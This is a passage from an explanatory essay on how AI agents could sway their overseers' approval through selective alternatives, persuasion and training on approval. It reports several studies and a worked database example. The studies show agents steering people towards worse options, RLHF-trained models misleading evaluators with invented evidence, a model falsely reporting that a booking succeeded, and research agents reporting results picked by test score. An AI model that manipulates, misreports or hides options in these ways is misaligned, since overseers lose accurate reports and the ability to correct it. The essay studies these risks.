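The experiment doesn't show that contrast caused the effect, though, because the lecturing agent did about as well without it. People may have assumed that an agent that said so much knew something about the traffic that the map didn't show. The sample was also small, and nobody had to drive the longer route.

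*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports an experiment with 1,192 people in which AI-generated explanations for false claims were more persuasive than honest explanations.

One possible safeguard is to tell people whose interests an explanation serves. Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered (2025) tested this in *Who Am I Dealing With?* with 120 people who helped robots choose a path. The designer wanted the robots to pass advertisements, and had arranged boxes and adjusted the robots so that the other paths looked worse or were impassable. Each advertisement delayed the participant by a few seconds. One group read why the robot preferred its path, for example that the robot was too wide for a gap on another path. A second group also read that the designer had narrowed the gap to send the robot past the advertisements.

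When there were two paths, 56 percent of the first group chose the one without advertisements, but only 18 percent of the second group did. The second group also trusted the robot and the designer more. Some participants' comments suggest that they took the designer's wish as part of their instructions, and the advertisements were only a minor drawback. An overseer with money at stake might react differently. Still, people may not discount an explanation even when they know the motive behind it.

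### Choosing an explanation after seeing the alternatives

It is hard to prove that someone has chosen a comparison to suit themselves, as shown by research on classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories such as "approve" and "reject". A counterfactual explanation tells a person what small change to their case would have changed the decision. For example, a rejected loan applicant might learn that they would have been approved if they earned €5,000 more. The foil is an imaginary applicant who would have got the loan, and there are usually many to choose from.

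Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, attacked the programs that search for these applicants. Many of these programs start from the real applicant and make small improvements until no further small step helps, so they can miss a nearer answer. Slack and colleagues trained classifiers to exploit this. An auditor who ran the usual search would find that men and women needed similar changes to get a loan. But after a tiny adjustment to a man's details, such as half a year of age, the same search would find a much easier route to approval. Across data on loans and violent crime, the adjustment made the required change 2 to 20 times smaller for the favoured group, and the classifiers were no less accurate.

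Later work found ways to do this without designing the classifier. Artelt, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations*, showed that tampering with the training data can make the suggested changes harder to carry out for one person, a group or everyone. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) considers a provider who controls neither the classifier nor the data but can generate several explanations and show the most convenient one. This is the method most like an agent's choice of foil.

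*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as cherry-picked if the provider has a rule for ranking the possible explanations and gives one that the rule doesn't rank first. In the paper's example, a bank tells Alice that she would have got a loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. The bank claims to prefer explanations that change the fewest things, but it could have told her that she would have got the loan if she were a man, which changes only one.

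The definition is of little use to an auditor if the provider can pick the ranking rule afterwards. Hinns and colleagues tested this on a standard census dataset, with a provider who avoided any explanation that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status. When the provider claimed to rank explanations by their overall distance from the real case, an auditor with the full code could see that some weren't the best. The auditor had more trouble when the provider claimed to rank them by the number of things changed, finding no discrepancies in the first ten cases and eight in a hundred.

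The same trick works on the database plans. Suppose the agent says that it compares its choice with the most similar plan, which fits Lipton's advice that a fact and its foil should have much in common. Judged by the size of the differences, R is closer to P, since it differs by one day and one point of risk, while S differs by three points of risk. Judged by the number of attributes that differ, S is closer, since it differs only in risk. Both rules are reasonable, so an agent that tries both before announcing one can choose whether R or S is the foil.

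Detection is harder still because the program that Hinns and colleagues used starts from random numbers, so honest runs also give different explanations. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the runs that avoided the sensitive attributes changed fewer things on average than the unrestricted ones. Hinns and colleagues therefore trust fixing the procedure beforehand more than inspecting the explanations later.

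### The option the overseer would otherwise choose

A helpful foil is the option the overseer would choose if the agent's choice were unavailable. In the database example, that is S. If the overseer's preferences are consistent, they only need to compare P with S, because a plan that beats the best alternative beats all of them. Showing that P beats R is almost no evidence that P is the best plan, since R could be the worst plan anyone would seriously consider.

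In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the predicted foil was what an untrained person would probably choose. That was useful for correcting the person's misconceptions, but not for exposing the AI's errors. An overseer who has never heard of S might otherwise choose Q. Contrasting P with Q would answer that overseer's question, and the agent would have to admit the extra risk, but the overseer could still approve P. So the foil should be what the overseer would choose from everything the agent has found, including plans the overseer doesn't know about.

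An agent can choose the wrong foil by honest mistake, because it has to estimate how much the overseer cares about time and risk. If it thinks that only speed matters, S ties with P, and the agent may regard R as the next closest competitor among the plans that do the work. Someone can check the foil afterwards by showing the overseer the other plans the agent found and asking which they would have taken instead of P. If the answer is S, the agent should have explained why it chose P rather than S.

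## Experiments on AI advice and human decisions

Asking overseers which plan they would have chosen instead of P works only if they have a view of their own, but the agent often gives its view first. In a trial that Anthropic published in October 2026, professional analysts usually chose the option their agent favoured, even though a coin flip had decided which option that would be.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

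In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied 50 people who practise causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with cause and effect. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news article, 65 percent of them had a postgraduate degree or at least six years of experience, and all had passed a test on the subject.

Each analyst spent about an hour with Claude Code on data from a fictional farming cooperative. About 40 percent of the cooperative's members had joined its subsidised advisory service, and the board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. The service had to raise productivity by about 3 to 4 percent to be worth extending, but the board hadn't said how to measure productivity.

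The analysts therefore had to make four decisions before recommending anything. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the two options for each.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield per dollar of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare how much each group changed after some farms joined | Compare the groups' levels and adjust for other differences |
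| Which farms to assess | Only those that joined | All members |
| How to weight farms | Each farm equally | By how much each farm produces |

Each decision had two defensible options, and the choice between them could move the result by several percentage points. For example, if the service raises harvests by 5 percent and costs by 3 percent, yield per hectare rises by 5 percent, which is above the board's threshold, but yield per dollar rises by only about 2 percent, which is below it.

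For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and a fifth flip did the same for the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for its side honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips. The researchers varied the agent's recommendation and its arguments together, but they did not vary the available options or give the analysts a list of them.

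### How often the analysts followed the agent

On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected if the agent had no influence. An analyst was therefore 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option if the agent favoured it than if the agent favoured the alternative.

IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese news report, adds that experience, education, self-rated expertise, or trust in AI did not reliably change this. But with only 50 participants, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference between experienced and inexperienced analysts.

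The effect on the final recommendation was smaller and less certain. Analysts were 17 points more likely to recommend a policy when the agent preferred it, but a difference that large could plausibly have arisen by chance (p = 0.069). Herdağdelen and colleagues also tested whether the agent could lead analysts to recommend a policy that didn't fit their own estimate. Such recommendations increased by 23 points, which was also not statistically significant.

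The agent still had a large indirect effect on the recommendation. Among analysts who recommended either extending or ending the service, the four coin flips for the analytical decisions predicted the recommendation 82 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory, but the result makes sense given how much each decision could move the estimate. An overseer who checks whether the conclusion follows from the numbers would find nothing wrong, because the agent's influence came earlier, when the analyst chose what to measure and how.

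Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60 percent of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, says that the agent gave its view first on 77 percent of decisions, so the figures on switching probably rest on a few dozen cases.

The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option. Herdağdelen and colleagues attribute its influence to "making the case for only one option." On 39 percent of decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, though they were free to ask and the agent would presumably have told them.

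The 86 percent figure is not an error rate, because the analysts' decisions had no right answer. Most research on overreliance requires one, since it counts how often people accept bad advice or reject good advice. The analysts' decisions resembled the choice between P and Q, which depends on how much the overseer values safety, rather than the choice between P and S. The trial shows that an agent can decide a close choice and that several close choices can add up to a different conclusion, but not that experts would follow an agent to a plainly worse option.

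### What the analysts said afterwards

When the analysts later explained their choices, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. Fifty-two percent rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, so forgetting can't explain the results. Nobody suspected that someone had set the agent's preferences in advance, and analysts who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendations as the rest.

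Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. The same is true of asking them for reasons. An overseer can defend an approval by repeating the agent's argument, so a company that requires a written defense of each approval can't be sure the overseer has thought the matter through. In Simonson's experiments, the decoy influenced students more when they had to justify their choice, and an agent's argument is a much more complete justification than a decoy.

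KIberblick compares the agent's effect to anchoring, in which the first number or proposal people hear pulls their later judgments towards it. Anchoring may be part of the explanation, since the agent usually spoke first. But the agent also gave arguments, and the trial can't separate their effect from the effect of speaking first. It also can't show whether the analysts were convinced or just went along to finish the job.

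### Limits, errors and suggested remedies

Herdağdelen and colleagues publicly registered their analysis plan, which helps prevent researchers from choosing the most flattering analysis after seeing the data. They registered it only after the first 17 participants had started, so the safeguard is weaker than usual. The trial also used a single task with synthetic data. The participating analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of experience in data analysis.

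The researchers told the agent to take a side, which is the most obvious difference from ordinary use. But an agent without that instruction still showed preferences, choosing the same five options in 91 percent of runs. Outside the trial, no coin flip spreads the agent's influence evenly, so many teams using the same model could make the same debatable choices and take their agreement as confirmation. Herdağdelen and colleagues warn of this false consensus, including in research on AI safety.

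The analysts did benefit from the agent. According to IT之家, 6 percent of analyses done with AI contained serious errors in method or code, compared with 55 percent of those done without it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The group without AI had only 11 people, who had chosen to work that way, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Even so, an overseer who gave up the agent because of the trial could easily end up with worse work.

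Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents present the strongest argument for each option, or ask for the user's opinion before giving their own. They also want software to make decision points visible during the work, and analysts to state their assumptions. They say organisations should identify which decisions need a person's independent judgment and set aside time for it. KIberblick adds that teams could record which alternatives the agent proposed and which a person examined.

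The trial didn't compare any of these remedies. Asking for the user's opinion first would show when the agent had changed it, but might not prevent the change, since the analysts who switched sides already had an opinion. Requiring the agent to argue for every option still lets it decide what counts as an option, so it could make the best possible case for both P and R without mentioning S.

### Agents with hidden incentives

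In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI agent can steer people towards clearly worse options. Their 233 participants each considered three hypothetical situations. Some participants considered purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medicine, and others considered emotional problems, such as a fight with a close friend or criticism at work.

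For each situation, the researchers wrote four options, one good and three bad. The bad purchases were a product that didn't exist, an excessive one and one that made the buyer dependent on it. The bad responses to emotional problems were avoidance, venting and self-blame. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI agent and then rated them again.

One agent tried to help. A second had a hidden incentive to promote one of the bad options, and a third had the same kind of incentive plus a set of established psychological tactics. The table shows how often people moved to a bad option or to the good one after the conversation.

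| Change after the conversation | Neutral agent (%) | Hidden incentive (%) | Hidden incentive and tactics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: moved to a bad option | 28 | 61 | 60 |
| Purchases: moved to the good option | 32 | 5 | 4 |
| Emotional problems: moved to a bad option | 13 | 42 | 42 |
| Emotional problems: moved to the good option | 28 | 12 | 13 |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for moves to a bad option in purchases, 62 percent with the hidden incentive and 36 percent with the neutral agent, but the difference is still 26 points. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes the version that *PNAS* published in September 2026. In that version, the hidden incentives raised the odds of preferring the inferior option by roughly five to eight times, with shifts of up to 38 percentage points for purchases and 20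 for emotional problems.

The psychological tactics added little, which suggests that an agent needs only a goal and ordinary conversational skill to steer people. In the purchase scenarios, 87 percent of people who talked to the second agent and 79 percent of those who talked to the third called it helpful, compared with 97.5 percent for the neutral agent. Unprompted, 13 percent of the second group and 29 percent of the third mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. Fewer than 10 percent of either group did so for emotional problems.

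Sabour and colleagues kept the list of options the same and varied the agent's goal, which changed its advice and arguments. Everyone could see the good option, but people still moved away from it. This makes it harder to believe that listing S would always protect an overseer of the database move from an agent that argued for P.

But these agents didn't have to be honest. The researchers classified about 4 percent of the third agent's responses about purchases as fabricated information. It is also hard to promote a nonexistent product without lying. Participants risked none of their own money. The experiment with deceptive route explanations is closer to honest steering towards a worse option, but it was small.

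An AI assistant can also worsen people's judgments simply by being wrong. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a study in which researchers at Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute asked 416 people to check AI outputs for factual errors, bias and unsafe actions. Some worked alone, and others had help from one of two AI assistants.

Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5 percent when people worked alone to 61.7 or 64.5 percent with an assistant. But when the AI was wrong, the share of errors that people caught fell from 36.7 percent to 20.6 percent. Buçinca and colleagues found a similar drop in their exercise experiment. In the newer study, good advice on the other questions offset the missed errors, so a company that measures only average accuracy could conclude that an assistant makes no difference to its overseers.

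### Research on persuasion

An agent that defends a proposal is trying to persuade, or at least doing something similar. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with increasingly skilled people in four experiments with 6,923 participants.

In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against a conversation unrelated to politics. Ordinary people shifted opinion by 4.7 points, winners of an earlier persuasion tournament by 7.2, elite competitive debaters by 8.3, and the AI systems by about 13. The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours researching them, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

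The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI system and see what it would have written in their place. This didn't significantly improve their results. But the AI system did no better than the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' pace and message length. In the first experiment, it had averaged 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half.

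The researchers conclude that AI systems persuade by delivering more information faster. If that also applies to an agent's report, the report's length can itself influence the overseer. An agent can list twenty true points in favour of P in less time than an overseer needs to check one. A word limit might reduce this influence, but it would also leave less space for alternatives and give an agent steering the overseer toward P an excuse to omit them.

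The AI systems' advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about an issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to the charity Save the Children.

These experiments varied who made the argument and, in one case, how much they could write. Participants judged one proposal at a time, so the results provide no evidence about which alternatives an agent should show or hide. A view on national policy is also easier to change than a decision with immediate consequences for the person making it, although the donations suggest that this difference isn't always decisive.

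Persuasion seems to be much less effective when it is slow and hidden. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave people a chatbot that covertly argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, a shift small enough that chance might account for it. They compare this to the small effect of campaign advertisements on how voters see a candidate. One openly persuasive conversation moved opinion about ten times as much.

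This experiment compared covert persuasion by a chatbot over eight weeks with open argument in one conversation. Its result need not conflict with the Anthropic trial. The analysts in that trial didn't know about the agent's instructions either, but the agent argued openly and hid only the reason for its preference. It also argued when the analysts had a decision to make and, in many cases, no opinion yet. Overseers receive approval requests under much the same conditions, so the small effect of covert persuasion in this experiment offers little reassurance.

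### How closely people check what they approve

The analysts in the trial discussed their decisions with the agent, but many approvals get less attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts for running commands and taking other actions, but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents.

Most commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate is not by itself a sign of carelessness. To find out how often people miss a dangerous one, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through the session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

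Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after fifty or more prompts. The automated check in auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers stopped 6 that it had allowed.

Anthropic published these figures to justify a change to its own product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose. The study varied the danger of the command and left out the agent's arguments and any alternatives. Still, the testers missed a danger that was on the screen, and an overseer in the same state of mind is even less likely to notice that a safer plan is missing.

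The rejection rate for plans is more encouraging because it suggests that people read them. But Anthropic doesn't report why users rejected plans or whether the rejected plans were worse than the accepted ones. A user who rejects a plan may want anything from a small correction to a different approach. A user could examine P carefully enough to correct three details and still never learn about S.

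Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a business runs on. Moving a company's main database is such a change, so the overseer would review P personally.

### Changing only the alternatives

There appears to be no published experiment that varies only the alternatives an agent chooses to show, while keeping its recommendation and arguments the same for everyone. One may exist under a hard-to-find name, but the best-known studies of AI advice all vary something else.

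The forest-fire game came close in one respect, because an AI system chose which tiles players could pick and the researchers varied how many it left available. But the system had no proposal of its own to get approved, and the researchers had trained it on the players' goal. BIT varied the list of options by adding a decoy subscription for some people, and also varied the kind of help people got from a chatbot. But the researchers wrote the options, and the chatbot only commented on them.

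This makes it hard to say how much of an agent's influence comes from its choice of alternatives. Simonson shifted a beer's share by 24 percentage points by changing which beer a decoy favoured, while Herdağdelen and colleagues shifted the share choosing an option by 72 points by changing which option the agent favoured. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but the larger figure suggests that a recommendation with arguments can influence people more than a decoy does. An agent writing a report can use both, but nobody has measured how much a well-chosen set of alternatives would add to a recommendation that people already follow 86 percent of the time. It might have the most effect on overseers who would otherwise have resisted the recommendation.

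## How training could teach an AI to choose favourable comparisons

In most of the experiments on AI advice, researchers told the agent which option to favour. Ordinary training could similarly slant an agent's list of alternatives without anyone asking for it.

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, a person or program gives that output a score called the reward, and the training software adjusts the model to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. When the scores come from people's judgments, developers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

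### From approval to reward

Suppose a developer trains the database agent on its overseers' verdicts. Each report contains a proposed plan and a list of alternatives. The agent receives a reward of 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection. The reward doesn't show whether the plan or the list led to the approval, so training makes both more likely.

Suppose also that the agent writes 1,000 reports and always proposes P. Half the reports have a fair list of alternatives that includes Q, and the other half list only weak alternatives such as R. Overseers approve P in 300 of the 500 reports with fair lists (60 percent) and 375 of the 500 with weak lists (75 percent).

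One simple training method is to keep the approved reports and train the agent to imitate them. Weak lists appear in 375 of the 675 approved reports, so in the next round the agent writes them 56 percent of the time. Each round multiplies the odds of a weak list by 75/60, or 1.25, so after ten rounds the agent writes one 90 percent of the time. The developer sees approval rise from 67.5 to about 73.5 percent, even though the agent has proposed P every time.

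Policy-gradient methods get there by many small adjustments. Let θ be the agent's preference for the weak list, and p the probability that it writes one:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

expected reward = 0.75p + 0.60(1 − p)

slope of expected reward with respect to θ = p(1 − p)(0.75 − 0.60)

When p is one half, the slope is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.0375. This is positive, so training increases θ. The slope shrinks as weak lists become more common, but it stays positive as long as overseers approve them more often than other lists.

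The agent can learn to write weak lists without intending anything or knowing how overseers think, as long as it writes one now and then and overseers approve those reports more often. If overseers distrusted weak lists and approved P only 50 percent of the time when they saw one, the slope would be −0.025 and training would favour fair lists. The experiments on disclosure suggest that people are seldom that suspicious, but nobody has measured the difference in approval rates for agents' reports.

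### Training on human approval

Two experiments from 2024 tested whether training on approval teaches models to win approval by misleading people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with about seven billion parameters, small by today's standards. They then paid people to judge either the models' answers to questions about a long passage, within three minutes, or the models' computer programs, within ten.

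| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval after training (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training (%) | Wrong outputs accepted after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward based on careful human judgments of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Questions, with a reward based on preferences from the public website Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs, with a reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

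The share of correct outputs barely changed. The trained models' wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In the question task, the trained model defended wrong answers with invented evidence or with convenient fragments of the passage. Of these behaviours, selecting real fragments is the most similar to leaving S off a list. But the evaluators always saw both possible answers, so the experiment didn't test how a model chooses which alternatives to show.

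When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being correct instead, its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the misleading answers came more from the reward than from reinforcement learning itself.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the user was wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Simulated users who tried it had a good experience and could then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the harmful consequences. The researchers acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic, but the result shows that training can teach a model to omit information when that leads to better ratings.

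In another setting, the user wanted to book a trip, but the model's booking tool failed. Training taught the model to say the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used a second AI model to remove problematic conversations from the training data. The model stopped lying but started talking users out of booking. A developer who filtered out slanted lists could likewise end up with an agent whose lists are slanted in ways the filter misses.

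Two other results suggest that slanted lists would be hard to find. When only 2 percent of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to recognise those users and behaved properly with the rest. An agent might similarly list fair alternatives for most overseers and weak ones for those in a hurry, and so pass a check of its average behaviour. In their written reasoning, the models also nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so an agent's stated reason for leaving out S may sound sensible.

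Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in several models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. All of them are old, so the results are a poor guide to how often a current model would behave this way.

### Baselines and results in AI-run research

Some AI systems now do research from the first idea to the finished paper, and many of their choices affect how good their own method looks. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on an invented puzzle that neither could have seen before.

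Each system had to choose four of 20 benchmarks (datasets for testing a method). The researchers showed it the best earlier score on each benchmark, which was higher for easier benchmarks. The AI Scientist v2 made 47.1 percent of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18.0 percent when it couldn't see the scores. Agent Laboratory mostly ignored difficulty and picked the first four benchmarks on the list in 82.4 percent of its runs.

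Choosing an easy benchmark differs somewhat from choosing a weak rival, because the earlier methods that a new method has to beat also scored well on the easy benchmark. Luo and colleagues note that neither system favoured the benchmarks on which its own method did well.

The systems showed a clearer bias in choosing which results to report. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate experiments, ranked by their results on the development data. They then reversed the results on the separate test data, so that the worst candidate had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never picked that candidate before the reversal, but picked it 49.0 percent of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1 to 10 percent. Choosing by test score inflates the reported result, because researchers are supposed to use test data only for a final check. Readers of the resulting paper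 see only the winning experiment, much as an overseer might see P and R but not S.

Luo and colleagues found no evidence that the systems deliberately misused metrics. Each system scored its candidates and kept the highest-scoring one, and the scoring step had access to the test results. This resembles the two-list case, except that the selection happened while the system was working rather than during training.

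The finished papers gave little sign of the problem. An AI auditor that read only the papers judged whether a paper had one of four such faults with 51 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When it also had the system's logs and code, its accuracy rose to 74 percent, but it still wrongly flagged 30 percent of the sound projects.

More recent agents write more convincing papers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, collected 117 papers by three coding agents. An AI reviewer that saw only the manuscripts scored those by Claude Code with the model Opus 4.6 about as highly as the average human submission to a leading conference. Other reviews also examined the agents' files, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the papers met the standard of a top venue. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the researcher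 David Africa rejected an agent's paper whose results seemed "clearly a result of post hoc choices". Newer models may do better.

None of this shows an agent choosing a weak baseline. Luo and colleagues supplied the earlier scores themselves, so the systems could not pick weak ones. No published experiment seems to have shown a trained model choosing weak alternatives unprompted. The reward argument gives a reason to expect this behaviour, and the closest behaviours observed are omitting harmful consequences and reporting only the best result.

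### When near copies mislead the reward model

Asking people to score every output would be too slow, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's choices, and use its scores as the reward. Most reward models assume Luce's rule, under which the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is on the list. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows that this assumption can lead training to favour outputs that most people don't want.

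Applied to the database plans, their example works as follows. Suppose 60 percent of overseers prefer Q to P, and the agent lists P, Q and a near copy of Q from a different contractor. The overseers who like Q split evenly between the two versions, so each gets 30 percent of the choices and P gets 40 percent. A reward model r that follows Luce's rule has to match these shares:

e^r(P) / e^r(Q) = 0.40 / 0.30, so r(P) − r(Q) = ln(4/3) ≈ 0.29

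It therefore gives P the higher score, and training on that score makes the agent propose P more often. If the list contained only P and Q, P's share would be 40 percent and Q's would be 60 percent, so Q would correctly score higher.

The copy of Q is as good as Q, and each overseer still gets the kind of plan they like. The error comes later, when the developer treats the overseers' choices as a measure of quality. A check for weak foils would not catch this error.

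Xu and colleagues also prove a more general result for two kinds of option, where versions of the same kind are interchangeable. In their model, the more popular kind gets the higher score only if people choose it more often than its average share of the places on lists that contain both kinds. Suppose the AI being trained writes the popular kind 80 percent of the time. That kind's average share is then 50 percent on lists of two, 60 percent on lists of three and 66 percent on lists of four. If 60 percent of people prefer the popular kind, it scores higher than the other kind with lists of two but lower with lists of four. Training on lists of four can therefore teach an AI that writes mostly what people prefer to stop doing so.

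Xu and colleagues tested this on real text by having GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" Simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 answer about 70 percent of the time. A reward model trained on pairs of answers picked the preferred answer in about 70 percent of tests. When each training list had one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, the reward model did worse than guessing. The experiment used only one question and no human annotators, but the theory predicts the same failure.

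*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a similar reversal in a simulation. RLHF chose the majority's favourite of two options, but when a third was added, it switched almost entirely to the less popular of the original two.

Standard RLHF mostly avoids this problem by asking people to compare two outputs at a time. Xu and colleagues point out that longer lists are common when a model suggests several replies and a person picks one. Coding agents ask users questions in much the same way, so a developer who trained on the answers could run into the problem.

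### Judges that are AI models

The reward often comes from another AI model acting as a judge, because people are slow and expensive. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested four such judges, the largest with 72 billion parameters. They took the answer a judge had ranked lower and rewrote it to sound more confident, wordier or more flattering. The judges changed their preference about 35 percent of the time when they compared the two answers, and about 9 percent of the time when they scored each answer separately. Comparing answers side by side seems to have made the judges more sensitive to differences that didn't matter.

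Some of these influences affect newer judges less. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that cheap judges strongly preferred longer answers but the most capable ones did not. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) found that language models from 2026 hardly changed their verdicts when two answers swapped places. But the same study found more bias in decision models, which cost about a thirty-seventh as much and return a probability for each option instead of text. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99 to 42 percent.

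Those studies changed the answers, their order or the text around them, but never added another answer. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju tested what happens when the list of answers changes in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (October 2026). They registered their hypotheses in advance and made 299,463 calls to Jev, a decision model from the company TypeSafe. Jev had to sort short texts, such as messages from bank customers, by topic. They first gave it the right label and the most plausible wrong label, then added a third.

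| Label added to the list | Typical shift in the log-odds between the right and wrong labels | Banking messages for which Jev's top choice changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated subject | 0.20–0.23 | 5.6 |
| Similar to the right label | 0.26–0.31 | 5.3 |
| Similar to the wrong label | 0.24–0.32 | 5.4 |
| Paraphrase of the wrong label | 0.43–0.52 | 14.7 |

The shifts are for texts about which Jev was somewhat unsure. They exclude the random variation between identical calls, which was about 0.15 to 0.17. A shift of 0.3 would move a probability of 70 percent to about 63 or 76 percent. Even the unrelated label, which received at most 0.1 percent of the probability, changed the odds between the other two labels.

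Adding a label similar to the wrong one made Jev favour the right one slightly more. This is the similarity effect. A decoy would instead have helped the label it resembled. Rajput and colleagues didn't include any option that was plainly worse than another, so this test doesn't show whether a plan like R would sway Jev.

Jev also largely avoided the error that Xu and colleagues described. When the researchers added a paraphrase of the wrong label, the right label's average probability fell from 65.6 to 64.0 percent, whereas under Luce's rule it would have fallen to about 49 percent.

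Shifts this small rarely change a verdict, but they could still affect training. If the reward is the judge's probability, an added option that consistently raises P's score by two percentage points creates a slope of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.005 towards listing that option.

### Whether decoys work on language models

Direct evidence on decoys is limited. In *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation*, He and Liu (2025) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3 models choices between phones, job candidates and other options, some with a decoy added. They list the decoy effect as one of six biases prevalent in these models. But in some versions of the phone question, the decoy cost $600 and the other phones $800 or $900, so the decoy wasn't worse in every respect.

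*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates an online shop in which an AI agent buys for customers. The platform could change the ranking of products, award badges and add decoys, and sellers could bid for prominence and write manipulative descriptions. The platform and sellers learned by trial and error what made them money, without knowing that the buying agent had biases. Customers ended up 37.1 percent worse off than in a fair market, and were worse off in all 100 runs. The effect disappeared when the agent had no biases.

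The simulation supports the claim that a learner can exploit a biased judge without understanding it, but decoys contributed almost nothing to the effect. Customers lost 29.4 percent when the buying agent's only bias was towards products in certain positions, and nothing when its only bias was towards products with decoys. An AI trained against such a judge might therefore learn to put P at the top of the list before it learned to add R. These figures depend on how Affonso set up the buying agent, which was a formula with biases based on earlier measurements of language models.

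*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) reports that, in tests with real models, AI shoppers chose the first product too often. Jev resisted most sales phrases but not the strongest claims of popularity. Since susceptibility varies this much between models and cues, a developer would have to test the judge that supplies the reward.

### Grading the plan without the agent's list

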